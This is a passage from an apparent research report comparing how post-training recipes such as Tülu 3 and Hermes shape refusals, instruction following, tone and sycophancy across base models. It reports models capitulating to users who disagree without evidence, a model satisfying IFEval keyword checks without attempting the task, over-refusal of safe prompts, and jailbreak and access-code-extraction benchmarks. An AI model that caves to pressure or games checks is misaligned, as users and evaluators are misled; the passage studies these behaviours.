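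The table also shows that the effect of the base model depends on the recipe. Moving from the 70B base to the 405B base raises the Hermes 3 score by 7.9 points but lowers the Tülu 3 score by 1.6. This is probably because Tülu 3's refusal examples hide more of the difference between the bases than Hermes 3's filtered data does. However, the developers also changed their training settings between sizes, and Tülu 3's score had less room to rise.

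Hermes 3 refuses more than its developer's aims would suggest. At 70B, it refuses 55% of HarmBench requests, and its XSTest score implies a higher rate for plainly worded unsafe requests. It gets 10.7% of the XSTest prompts wrong, or about 48. Even if all 48 errors were answers to unsafe requests, it would still have refused 152 of the 200 unsafe requests, or 76%. Jailbreaks easily overcome these refusals, as its score of 26.7 on Do-Anything-Now shows.

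Llama's pretraining is a plausible source of these refusals, but Nous Research's filter may also have missed some refusals in the Hermes training data. A few hundred among hundreds of thousands of conversations could be enough to teach the model to refuse, since models can generalize from a small number of examples. Removing any refusals from the public Hermes 3 dataset and retraining the model would help settle the question.

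### The same pattern in Olmo 3

Ai2 changed its safety measure for Olmo 3, so the new averages are not comparable with Tülu 3's. The average that Ettinger and colleagues report includes WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge on which wrong answers raise the score, so a model can improve by knowing less, without refusing anything. The average still includes XSTest, on which the 7B Think model scores 91.6 after SFT, 91.6 after DPO and 90.9 at the end, much like the Tülu 3 models.

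*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Ai2, tested twelve 7B checkpoints of Olmo 3 on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each final answer gave real help with the request. The table shows the percentage that did, so lower is safer.

| Olmo 3 7B checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
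|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, finished | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Think, finished | 7.6 | 15.3 |

As with Tülu 3, most of the safety gain comes from SFT, and DPO then makes both the Instruct and the Think model less safe. Reinforcement learning recovers some of the loss on SORRY-Bench, but neither finished model is as safe as the Instruct model was after SFT. This is good evidence that the pattern is not limited to Ai2's own tests or classifier.

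Latif and colleagues measure harmful help, which is related to refusal but distinct from it. The base model gave harmful help on 39% of requests, but it did not necessarily refuse the other 61%. A base model often fails to answer at all, and the judge counts such output as safe.

They also tested versions that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no SFT examples of refusing. On SORRY-Bench, training on precise instructions cut the unsafe rate from the base model's 39.0% to 10.3%, while training on general chat raised it to 55.7%. The rate was 35.1% after mathematics training and 25.7% after code training. With the same base model, the choice of reinforcement-learning task alone changes the unsafe rate by up to 45 points. Some of that difference may reflect how well the model can answer rather than how willing it is to help.

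### Hermes 4 without reasoning

Nous Research trained the Hermes 4 models on one dataset, starting from base models by two makers. It also ran RefusalBench on the makers' own assistants at two of the sizes, which gives four scores with reasoning off.

| Base model | Maker's own recipe | Hermes 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 | 43.2 | +21.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 23.4 | 39.9 | +16.5 |

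Hermes 4 raises the score by about the same amount on both bases. The two increases differ by 5.0 points, but this difference is calculated from four scores and has a standard error of up to 7. The bases differ by 1.7 points under their makers' recipes and by 3.3 points in the other direction under Hermes 4. On this evidence, refusals without reasoning depend much more on the recipe than on the base.

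The table does not fully separate the recipe from the base model, however. The "maker's own recipe" column contains two recipes, Meta's and Alibaba's, so the bases could differ by more than the 1.7-point gap if the recipes happen to offset the difference. The Hermes 4 column gives a cleaner comparison, but its 405B Llama model is 29 times as large as its Qwen model. Hermes 4 70B, which also uses Llama, scores 49.0. That is further from the 405B model's score than the Qwen model's score is, and the scores do not rise or fall steadily with size.

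### Hermes 4 with reasoning

The results no longer agree across bases when the models reason before they answer. The table also includes Hermes 4.3, two Cogito models that Deep Cogito built on Llama, and a larger Qwen3 assistant from Alibaba.

| Model | Base | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 | 39.9 | 74.3 | +34.4 |
| Hermes 4 70B | Llama 3.1 | 49.0 | 59.5 | +10.5 |
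| Hermes 4 405B | Llama 3.1 | 43.2 | 57.1 | +13.9 |
| Hermes 4.3 36B | Seed-OSS | 74.6 | 72.3 | −2.3 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 | 23.4 | 42.2 | +18.8 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 235B | Qwen3 | 15.3 | 34.3 | +19.0 |
| Cogito 70B | Llama | 13.3 | 15.3 | +2.0 |
| Cogito 405B | Llama | 12.1 | 15.4 | +3.3 |

With reasoning on, the Qwen version of Hermes 4 scores 14.8 points higher than the 70B Llama version and 17.2 points higher than the 405B version. Both gaps are around three standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. The recipe has a larger effect, with Hermes 4 on Qwen3 14B scoring 32.1 points higher than Alibaba's assistant on the same model.

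Reasoning also raises scores by 19 to 34 points on the Qwen3 models and by 2 to 14 points on the Llama models, regardless of who did the post-training. This suggests that something in the Qwen3 base weakens refusals once the model starts to reason. Hermes 4 14B probably started from Qwen3-14B-Base, and if it did, Alibaba's post-training can't be the common cause.

Latif and colleagues found a change in the same direction with a different test. They switched reasoning on and off in four of Alibaba's smaller Qwen3 assistants without changing the weights. The share of unsafe answers rose every time:

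| Qwen3 size | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

These increases are much smaller than those on RefusalBench, but the requests and scoring differ. Latif and colleagues suggest that the aim of completing a task may compete with the aim of refusing, though they do not claim to have identified the cause. They also cite earlier work in which safety training mainly affected the first few tokens of a response. That could matter here because a model that has learned to open with an apology no longer starts that way when it has to write out its thinking first.

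Another weakness of the Hermes 4 comparison is that only the Qwen version received an extra length-control stage. That stage's prompts had nothing to do with refusals, but further training on unrelated material can weaken refusals. Nvidia's Nemotron, for example, is Meta's 70B assistant with more training. It scores 69.0 on the Tülu 3 safety average, against 76.5 for the original, and 36.3 on Do-Anything-Now, against 80.0. Length control might also have made the Qwen version more likely to answer in general.

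This can't be the whole explanation, since Alibaba's Qwen3 models also gain about 19 points from reasoning without Nous Research's extra stage, but it could account for some of the remaining difference. The most direct test would be to run RefusalBench on the 14B model from before length control. Another test would be to give the 70B Llama version the same extra stage.

### Hermes 4.3 and the missing 74.3

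Hermes 4.3, built on ByteDance's Seed-OSS, is the only model in the table that scores slightly lower with reasoning on, but the 2.3-point difference is well within the margin of error. With reasoning off, it scores 25.6 points higher than any Hermes 4 model. The new base could explain this increase, but Nous Research also enlarged the training set. It did not list a RefusalBench score for ByteDance's own assistant, so there is no estimate of how much Seed-OSS refuses under another recipe.

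On the model card, which Hugging Face's *Hermes-4.3-36B* reproduces, Nous Research presents 74.6 as a new record and gives its previous best as 59.5, from Hermes 4 70B. That leaves out the 14B model, for which Teknium and colleagues had already reported 74.3. The card's table omits it as well. The real improvement on the previous best is 0.3 points, too small to mean anything with 166 prompts. (Nous Research limits the claim to models that are not "abliterated", meaning that nobody has edited their weights to remove the internal signal associated with refusing.)

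The card also labels the scores as the percentage of questions answered, which is wrong for the three categories in which refusals earn credit.

Without the 14B model, the table shows Llama-based Hermes models scoring in the 40s and 50s, then a jump to the 70s with a new base and a larger dataset. But the 14B model, which is based on Qwen and trained on the original Hermes 4 data, had already scored in the 70s when reasoning, so the larger dataset wasn't necessary to reach that level. Hermes 4.3 is the first of these models to score that high without reasoning, and its base, its data or both could be the reason.

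## Does steerability carry over from one base model to another?

The same training usually makes any base model better at following instructions, but on some tests the resulting models still score 10 to 25 points apart. This finding covers instructions whose results a program or a judge can mark as pass or fail. It is unknown whether role-playing ability also carries over. Nous Research makes the strongest claims about role-playing, but supports them with sample replies instead of scores and does not compare its own models across bases.

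Steerability covers both obeying exact constraints, such as writing three paragraphs, and taking on a role or viewpoint set by a system prompt, such as speaking as a pirate even after the user changes the subject. A model can be good at one of these and poor at the other.

### What IFEval checks

IFEval, the usual test of the first ability, combines an ordinary task with up to three constraints. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) explains that the constraints come from 25 templates, each with a short Python function that checks the answer. One template limits the number of sentences, and others require certain keywords or highlighted passages. Strict scoring checks the answer as written, while loose scoring first removes opening or closing lines and some formatting, so a model doesn't fail just because it began with a pleasantry.

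The functions do not check whether the answer is any good. Pyatkin and colleagues give an example from a model they had trained heavily on such constraints. The prompt asked a question about a flower shop's profits and also asked for certain keywords and highlighted text. The model repeatedly printed the keywords in bold and did not attempt the problem.

### IFEval scores under Tülu 3

Tülu 3 8B, built on Llama 3.1, scores 82.4 on IFEval. OLMo 2 Instruct scores 72.3 at 7B, 82.6 at 13B and 85.6 at 32B. The 7B model is therefore 10.1 points behind Tülu 3 8B, and it takes the 13B model to match it. Pyatkin and colleagues list Tülu 3 8B at 72.8 after SFT and 81.1 after DPO, so the finished OLMo 2 7B model scores about the same as Tülu 3 8B did after SFT alone.

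Tülu 3's RLVR stage targets the types of constraint in IFEval. To test models on constraints they had not been trained on, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints. One requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Tülu 3 8B scores only 28.9 on IFBench.

They also trained models from three families with reinforcement learning that rewarded only obeying constraints. The training constraints came from IFEval and a further set of 29, none of them in IFBench. Some runs started from base models and others from already post-trained models.

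| Starting point | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B after DPO (Llama) | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B assistant | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

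Llama and Qwen respond almost identically to the training, while OLMo 2 finishes more than 17 points behind Llama on IFEval whether training starts from the base or the post-trained models. On IFBench, the gap is 7.5 points when training starts from the base models, which is less than two standard errors with 300 prompts, and there is no gap when it starts from the post-trained models.

OLMo 2 matches the others on new constraints but trails far behind on the ones it was trained on, which is odd. The cause may be how Pyatkin and colleagues ran or scored OLMo 2. They do not give the model's size next to the result, and their starting score of 61.7 is also about 10 points below the lowest of the scores from Walsh and colleagues for the 7B, 13B and 32B models. The table is evidence that OLMo 2 is weaker on IFEval, but the size of the gap is doubtful.

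This training also lowered the Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval 2, which rates general answers, from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues recovered most of the loss by adding a reward for answering the prompt well, but the model then scored only 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench. So a recipe can raise IFEval scores on several base models while making them less useful.

### IFEval scores under Hermes

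Nous Research advertises Hermes 3 as "highly steerable", but it scores lower on IFEval than Meta's assistants built on the same Llama bases. Teknium and colleagues report strict scores of 62.3 for Hermes 3 at 8B, 81.2 at 70B and 84.9 at 405B, which are 17.9, 6.0 and 2.2 points below Meta's. The 8B model's DPO trial reached 66.7, still more than 13 points behind. The choice of recipe matters much more on the smallest base, perhaps because a larger one needs fewer examples to learn to obey a constraint.

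For Hermes 4, Teknium and colleagues used loose scoring and tested each model with reasoning on and off.

| Model | Base | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 | 78.8 | 74.8 |
| Hermes 4 70B | Llama 3.1 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Hermes 4 405B | Llama 3.1 | 84.9 | 81.5 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 | 92.1 | 91.6 |
| Cogito 405B | Llama | 91.8 | 91.6 |

The 14B Qwen version of Hermes 4 scores 3 to 4 points below the 70B Llama version. Scores rise steadily with size, so size alone could explain the gap. The post-training recipe has a larger effect. With reasoning on, Alibaba's assistant leads Hermes 4 by 16.8 points at 14B, and Cogito leads it by 10.1 points at 405B.

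Reasoning lowers the scores of all three Hermes 4 models by 3.4 to 4.0 points and hardly changes those of the other two models. This drop appears to come from the recipe, unlike the effect of reasoning on refusals, which was much larger on Qwen. The long reasoning between the constraint and the final answer may cause the drop, but Alibaba's model also reasons at length and loses almost nothing.

Hermes 4 was also trained on these constraints, since its rejection sampling used a set of checkable instructions from Ai2. One of them, writing every Nth word in French, is also among the supposedly unseen constraints in IFBench. Teknium and colleagues report no IFBench score for Hermes 4. A fair score would have to exclude any constraints used in the model's training.

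### The same system-prompt training on four bases

In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness*, Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained four base models on the same data and tested whether they kept following system prompt instructions regardless of what the user wrote later. They did not test the released Tülu 3, OLMo 2 or Hermes assistants, but about a quarter of the SFT examples and a third of the preference pairs they used came from Tülu 3 data.

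The rest of the data includes system prompts that people wrote for real chatbots. In one, the model is Carlos the Duck, who lives in Baltimore's harbour and may answer only with quacks and descriptions of his actions. For the training data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote user messages that fit each prompt and others that conflict with it, such as an order for Carlos to speak English.

Mu and colleagues used five tests:

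- **System-IFEval** moves IFEval's constraints into the system prompt and leaves the task in the user's message.
- **RealGuardrails, handwritten** has 239 cases based on 14 real system prompts that were not in the training data. Some of the user messages conflict with the prompt.
- **RealGuardrails, distractors** uses the same 14 prompts and fills the conversation with examples of unrelated tasks.
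- **System-Rules** gives the model rules, then has the user try to get it to break them.
- **TensorTrust** comes from a game in which attackers try to extract or bypass an access code.

The table shows each score after SFT and then after DPO.

| Test | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System-IFEval | 59.4 → 77.9 | 39.8 → 69.1 | 44.5 → 64.9 | 53.8 → 68.7 |
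| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 46.0 → 64.9 | 35.6 → 56.5 | 31.0 → 45.6 | 37.7 → 56.9 |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 24.6 → 66.7 | 26.6 → 52.2 | 26.4 → 49.0 | 31.5 → 74.0 |
| System-Rules | 72.9 → 72.7 | 64.9 → 67.1 | 76.9 → 69.5 | 64.0 → 63.4 |
| TensorTrust | 73.1 → 77.1 | 64.8 → 74.8 | 64.1 → 68.8 | 63.9 → 54.9 |

On the first three tests, DPO raises every base model's score by at least 14 points, so in that sense the training carries over well. But the differences between base models remain large, and DPO can widen them. The distractor scores are within 7 points of each other after SFT but as much as 25 points apart after DPO.

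No base is the most steerable on every test. Qwen is best at ignoring distractors and worst on System-Rules and TensorTrust, where DPO lowers its score by 9 points. OLMo 2 7B comes last on the first three tests, behind a Llama model less than half its size, though some of those gaps are within the margin of error. On System-IFEval it is 13.0 points behind Llama 3 8B, close to the 10.1-point gap between Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on the original IFEval. Two teams using different recipes found OLMo 2 7B weaker at following precise instructions. Training settings may be part of the reason, since Ai2 found that OLMo 2 needs higher learning rates than Llama.

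The same preference pairs can also affect different base models differently. System-Rules includes both prohibitions and requirements. In the basic cases, where the user's request conflicts with a rule but uses no tricks, OLMo 2's pass rate after DPO fell from 92.9 to 59.6 on prohibitions and rose from 60.4 to 81.2 on requirements. Qwen's pass rates moved in the same directions. Llama 3 8B's barely changed, falling 4.0 points on prohibitions and rising 3.6 on requirements.

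Mu and colleagues also gave the models an extra signal labeling each token as system, user or assistant. This raised Qwen's System-Rules score after SFT by 13.8 points and the other three models' scores by 1.5 points or less. Qwen may have been worse than the others at distinguishing these sources, although the signal did not consistently improve its scores on the other tests.

### Hermes and the empty system prompt

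Teknium and colleagues write that Hermes 3 models try to place themselves in the world that the system prompt describes. They add that when the system prompt is empty, the 405B model does not always act as a helpful assistant. Their evidence is one exchange in which a user says hello and asks who the model is, and it replies as a person with amnesia, looking around in confusion and rubbing its head.

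The Hermes 3 Technical Report says that sensitivity to the system prompt is most pronounced at 405B, but it does not report how often the model replies this way or show the smaller models' replies to the same message. A base model has no fixed identity, so the reply could come from Llama's pretraining. It could also come from the roleplaying data in Hermes 3's training set, because it puts gestures between asterisks, as people do in online roleplay. Testing Hermes 3 and Meta's 405B assistant many times with an empty system prompt would help separate these explanations.

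### How Nous Research probed Hermes 4

In the Hermes 4 paper, Teknium and colleagues compared replies from Hermes 4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The appendix prints four prompts, with one reply from each model. Three have no system prompt and ask for a poem in the style of H. P. Lovecraft, an account of wrongs by the Chinese and American governments, and a roleplay between two supervillains. The fourth sets up a cold, mocking character called "operator" who refuses to flatter the user.

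In the supervillain test, Hermes 4 played its part. Claude and gpt-oss-120b refused, and GPT-5 offered a plot to take over the snack industry. DeepSeek R1 also agreed to play, but wrote both villains' lines. The test supports the claim that Hermes 4 readily takes on a role, though much of the contrast comes from other models' refusals.

The "operator" replies are less convincing. Teknium and colleagues say that the prompt changed how Hermes 4 reasoned, while most models changed only their surface politeness. But DeepSeek R1's reasoning also included plans for how to mock the user and when to hint at affection. The system prompt specified a clipped, fragmented tone, with "hello." as an example. Claude opened with that word. Hermes 4 opened with a stage direction about leaning back in a chair, and later had its character slam a palm on the desk and wrote in capitals. It acted the character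 more vividly but followed the description less exactly, which is consistent with its modest IFEval scores.

In a separate probe, Teknium and colleagues changed the prompt template, replacing the word "assistant" before the model's turn with "me". They report that Hermes 4 then often spoke in the first person as a peer, with fewer disclaimers about being an AI, and that the baseline models reacted very differently. Post-training teaches a model what to write after the word "assistant", so an unfamiliar label could weaken the assistant's manner and leave more room for habits from pretraining. But the probe also used "an appropriate system prompt", which they do not quote, so the new label may not explain the whole change. The report gives no count to support "often", and its appendix has no example of this probe.

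The appendix labels the model "Hermes 4" without giving a size. The RefusalBench chart in the same report uses that label for the 405B model, so the replies may come from 405B as well. Teknium and colleagues edited Llama 3's template, whereas the Qwen-based 14B model uses ChatML. The 14B model was therefore probably not part of the "me" probe, and nothing shows that it was part of the other probes.

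These probes are qualitative and come from the developer. There seems to be no independent test of how well Hermes models adopt personas, and no published comparison of the Llama and Qwen versions in the same role. Running RealGuardrails on Hermes 4 14B and 70B, and on Alibaba's and Meta's assistants of the same sizes, could supply part of that comparison. It would show whether each model keeps to its role under pressure, but not how well it plays the part, because Mu and colleagues left out instructions that have no clear pass or fail, such as being funny.

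## Does tone carry over from one base model to another?

Recipes clearly change a model's tone, and one recipe designed to do so gave three different models much the same character. It is less certain that the Tülu 3 and Hermes recipes each produce the same tone on different base models. There seems to be no published count of hedges or stock phrases for either recipe on two base models, and most of the scores come from judges that grade tone and quality together.

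Tone here means a model's manner when nobody has asked for a particular one. It includes hedging, stock phrases, agreement with the user and prose style, but not role-play on request, which is a separate ability.

### A stock phrase traced to the training data

Ai2 removed prompts that mentioned a date cutoff from the SFT mix for OLMo 2 1B and 32B because it had linked those prompts to models inventing knowledge cutoff dates and opening answers with "As an AI language model...". Ai2 had already trained the 7B and 13B models on those prompts.

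The Llama versions of Tülu 3 trained on nearly the same SFT prompts as OLMo 2 7B and 13B. If Ai2's explanation is right, they should share the habit even though their base model is different. A simple test would be to count the phrase in answers from Tülu 3 8B, OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 32B. This would not perfectly isolate the filter's effect, because Ai2 also changed the 32B model's data in other ways.

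Teknium and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 often added disclaimers that they were AIs, even when a prompt was clearly fictional, while Hermes 4 tended to answer without them. This is a qualitative impression, and the models differ in both base and recipe.

### Hedging under four recipes on one base

Counts of hedging exist only for different recipes on the same base model. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four assistants built on Llama 3.1 8B: Meta's own, Tülu 3 after DPO, the finished Tülu 3, and a version DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model.

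In each exchange, one model replied to a forum post, and a second model replied to the first. With 16 ordered pairs of models and 100,000 posts, there were 1.6 million exchanges. A reply counted as hedged if its last paragraph contained any of 18 expressions, such as "perhaps", "might" or "I think". Zhang and colleagues ignored earlier paragraphs so that a reasoning model's thinking would not count as part of its answer. The table shows the percentage of second replies that counted as hedged.

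| First reply from | Meta's assistant | Tülu 3 after DPO | Tülu 3, finished | DeepSeek's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's assistant | 40 | 28 | 29 | 20 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 34 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Tülu 3, finished | 35 | 24 | 23 | 16 |
| DeepSeek's version | 40 | 20 | 22 | 34 |

With the same partner, Meta's assistant hedges 11 to 20 points more often than either version of Tülu 3. The two Tülu 3 versions differ by at most 2 points, so RLVR barely changed how often the model hedges, as expected given that its rewards don't depend on tone.

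DeepSeek's version has the lowest overall hedging rate, at 22%, but its ranking depends on how hedging is measured. Its last paragraphs are about a fifth shorter than the other models', which leaves less room for a hedge. Per thousand characters, it hedges more than Tülu 3. When Zhang and colleagues counted the whole reply, including the reasoning, they found a hedge in 93% of its replies, compared with 29% to 40% for the other three.

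DeepSeek's version also adapts the most to its partner. It hedges in 34% of replies to a copy of itself but 16% of replies to Tülu 3. Zhang and colleagues use this 18-point spread as their headline result and compare it with the largest gap between model families, 7.5 points. But the spread measures how much one model's tone changes with its conversation partner, not how much two recipes differ.

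First replies are a better guide to a model's default tone because the model has no conversation partner yet. In first replies, changing the recipe within a family moves the hedging rate by up to 19.5 points, while models from four families differ by up to 23.4. The two figures may not count the same parts of a reply, but they give little reason to think that recipe affects default hedging more than family does. The gap between families can't be attributed to the base models alone, because the recipes differ too.

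The count of hedges is also rough. A word list can count "might" where it softens nothing and miss hedges that use other words. Zhang and colleagues had another model, Qwen 2.5 14B, label a sample of replies, and measured its agreement with the word list using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if the two agree as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree. For hedging, kappa was 0.70 on the models from four families but only 0.38 on the Llama versions.

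Such errors cancel out if they are equally common for every model, but not if one recipe makes models use a particular word unusually often. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the ten expressions whose use varied most between families, the largest gaps between recipes and between families both shrank by more than a third. Neither gap disappeared, so the differences in hedging are probably real, but their exact size is uncertain.

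### AlpacaEval scores on Llama and OLMo 2

AlpacaEval 2 is the nearest thing to a measure of tone for one recipe on two base models. A judge model chooses between the tested model's answer and one from a fixed reference model, and the win rate is corrected for length. Tülu 3 8B scores 34.5 and OLMo 2 7B Instruct 29.1.

This 5.4-point gap could reflect tone, but a judge gives one verdict on the whole answer. An answer can lose because it is stiff, because it is wrong or because it misses the point of the question, and the win rate doesn't record the reason. The scores for OLMo 2 after each stage suggest that quality matters a great deal:

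| OLMo 2 size | After SFT | After DPO | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.4 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| 7B | 10.2 | 27.9 | 29.1 |
| 13B | 11.5 | 38.3 | 39.5 |
| 32B | 16.9 | 44.1 | 42.8 |

DPO adds 27 points at 32B but only 7 at 1B. A small model can learn some habits, such as refusing, as well as a large one, so we would expect the 1B model to have gained more if the judge mainly rewarded a pleasant manner. More likely, it learned some of that manner but still wrote worse answers. RLVR changes the score by no more than 1.3 points at any size, which is consistent with its small effect on hedging.

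### Hermes 4's writing with and without reasoning

Teknium and colleagues tested Hermes 4 on EQBench3, which covers emotionally difficult conversations, and on Creative Writing v3, which covers fiction. A judge model grades the answers in both. Each cell gives the score with reasoning on, then the score with reasoning off.

| Model | Base | EQBench3 | Creative Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 14B | Qwen3 | 77.2 / 58.0 | 61.6 / 35.5 |
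| Hermes 4 70B | Llama 3.1 | 84.7 / 73.9 | 77.5 / 49.1 |
| Hermes 4 405B | Llama 3.1 | 85.5 / 74.6 | 79.3 / 50.6 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 | 74.8 / 69.7 | 66.6 / 51.6 |
| Cogito 70B | Llama | 65.7 / 68.1 | 63.6 / 65.5 |
| Cogito 405B | Llama | 67.2 / 69.5 | 67.4 / 67.9 |

Reasoning raises Hermes 4's Creative Writing score by 26 to 29 points, whether the base is Qwen or Llama. It slightly lowers the scores of the Cogito models, which also start from Llama. The large gain therefore seems to come from the Hermes recipe and to carry over between bases, possibly because the Hermes 4 data consists mostly of reasoning samples, so the models were trained much less on writing well without a plan. On EQBench3 the gain varies more between bases, at 19 points on Qwen and about 11 on Llama.

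The Qwen version scores 7.5 to 15.9 points below the 70B Llama version across both tests and both modes. Size may explain this gap, although going from 70B to 405B adds less than 2 points. The recipe can matter just as much, since Alibaba's own assistant beats Hermes 4 14B by 16.1 points on Creative Writing with reasoning off.

Like AlpacaEval scores, these scores mix tone with quality. A model that plans a story before writing it may produce a better plot, a more distinctive voice or both, and any of these would raise the judge's grade.

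### When does a model learn to agree with the user?

Agreement with the user is easier to separate from quality, because a test can keep the question the same and change only the user's opinion. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, did this with 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of models, including Tülu 3, Hermes 3 and OLMo 2. (Sycophancy is giving way to a user who offers no new evidence.)

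Each trial begins with a short first-person story. In one, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The model has to judge whether the act was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai write its first verdict and run the trial once with each option. The user then states an opinion, makes a bare challenge such as "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict.

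From these trials, Huang and Cai calculate two quantities. Deference is how far the second verdict moves towards whichever opinion the user states. Capitulation is the extra chance that the model abandons its first verdict under pressure:

capitulation = P(change of verdict | pressure) − P(change of verdict | neutral remark)

The subtraction is necessary because models also change their verdicts without pressure. One pretraining checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B changed its verdicts 46% of the time after the neutral remark.

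Huang and Cai also ran the test on 240 factual claims, with "true" and "false" as the verdicts. The next table shows how far models built on Llama 3.1 capitulated to a stated opinion on these claims, in percentage points, when tested in a chat format.

| Size | Base model | Tülu 3 | Meta's assistant | Hermes 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 13 | 23 | 37 | 31 |
| 70B | 23 | 15 | 11 | 26 |

All three recipes make the 8B model give way more often, but Tülu 3 and Meta's recipe make the 70B model give way less often. Of the three assistants, Tülu 3 gives way least often at 8B and Meta's does at 70B, so a recipe's effect depends on the base model.

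In most of these lines, sycophancy was present before post-training, though people often attribute it to preference training. In Olmo 3 7B, capitulation on the moral stories rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when Ai2 introduced data containing instructions. The typical change from base to finished model was 11 points, up in some lines and down in others.

Averages hide which questions make a model give up its verdict. In the peanut story, the chance that Hermes 3 8B drops its verdict rises from 12% to 94% when a user disagrees. For Meta's assistant, which is built on the same base model, it rises only from 49% to 60%.

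To find out when this pattern forms, Huang and Cai used earlier checkpoints to predict how strongly pressure would affect the finished model on each story. They first predicted from the checkpoint's answers without pressure, then added its responses to pressure. With E for the total squared error on stories held out from the fitting, their score is

I = 1 − E(with responses to pressure) / E(without them)

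A score of 0 means the checkpoint's responses to pressure do not improve the prediction, and 1 means they remove all the remaining error.

Huang and Cai compared pretraining checkpoints with finished models 405 times across 29 lines, and 403 of the comparisons scored below 0.10. They also followed nine recipes stage by stage. Among these, the released SFT checkpoints of the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models scored between 0.39 and 0.89, and the DPO checkpoints between 0.78 and 0.97. So a base model may already be inclined to agree, but SFT and DPO largely determine which questions it gives way on.

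With Tülu 3 8B, the score for stated opinions is 0.03 at the Llama base, 0.44 after SFT and 0.85 after DPO. Using Meta's assistant, a finished model from the same base, to predict the Tülu 3 pattern gives a score of only 0.19.

Reinforcement learning after DPO usually changes the pattern only slightly. The exception is OLMo 2 32B, which developed most of its pattern during RLVR, the stage in which its safety score also fell. GRPO alone can't explain this, because Ai2 also used it for OLMo 2 1B, which already had more than half of its final pattern after SFT.

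Models that skip SFT and DPO keep more of the base model's pattern. Ai2 trained five versions of Olmo 3 7B with reinforcement learning straight from the base, and the base predicted their patterns with scores of 0.33 to 0.94. (In a chat format, the range was 0.05 to 0.76.)

Huang and Cai compare each model's pattern with its own earlier stages and with other models from the same base. Their comparisons show that different recipes produce different patterns on the same base, but don't show whether one recipe produces the same pattern on different bases. A direct comparison of Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, both of which they have already tested, would address this.

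### One character trained into three models

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) applied one method to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Google's Gemma 3 4B. They trained each model to adopt 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic and loving ones. The models' makers had already post-trained all three as assistants, so the models' initial differences reflect that training as well as their bases.

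For each character, the team wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Another model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts with these statements in its system prompt. The model in training answered the same prompts without them, and DPO trained it to favor GLM's answers over its own. The resulting model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on them in a final round of SFT.

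To measure tone, Maiya and colleagues told a model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which it had chosen. A judge then guessed the trait from the model's answer. After 25,000 such choices, the team ranked about 150 traits by how strongly the model favoured them. Before training, Qwen leaned towards methodical and formal traits, Llama towards colloquial ones, and Gemma towards excitable, enthusiastic and anxious ones.

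Before training, the average rank correlation between the three models' trait rankings was 0.44, where 1 would mean identical rankings. After training on the loving character, it rose to 0.87. Part of this rise may have come from training making the rankings more reliable. Most traits had similar scores before training, so small errors could easily change their order, and training spread the scores out. GLM 4.5 Air also served as the judge, so its version of a loving manner shaped both the training and the measurement.

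Even so, the result makes it plausible that Tülu 3 gives different base models a similar tone, since GPT-4o wrote many of its SFT answers and judged its preference pairs. But the effect may be weaker, because Tülu 3 was not designed to produce a particular character and its preferred answers come from many models.

The trained models still differed in how firmly they kept to a character. In one test, the original assistant wrote the first answer in its usual tone, and the trained version then responded to "Tell me more". A classifier that predicted the intended character from the second answer scored 0.95 out of 1 for Llama and Gemma but 0.86 for Qwen, which was more likely to return to the manner of an ordinary assistant.

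## How clean does open data make these comparisons?

Open post-training data lets anyone check that two assistants were trained on the same examples. Finding out why their base models differed to begin with would take open pretraining data for both, and among the base models compared so far, only Ai2's have it. Another problem, visible in Ai2's data, is that much of the last part of OLMo 2's pretraining looks like post-training.

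### What open data makes possible

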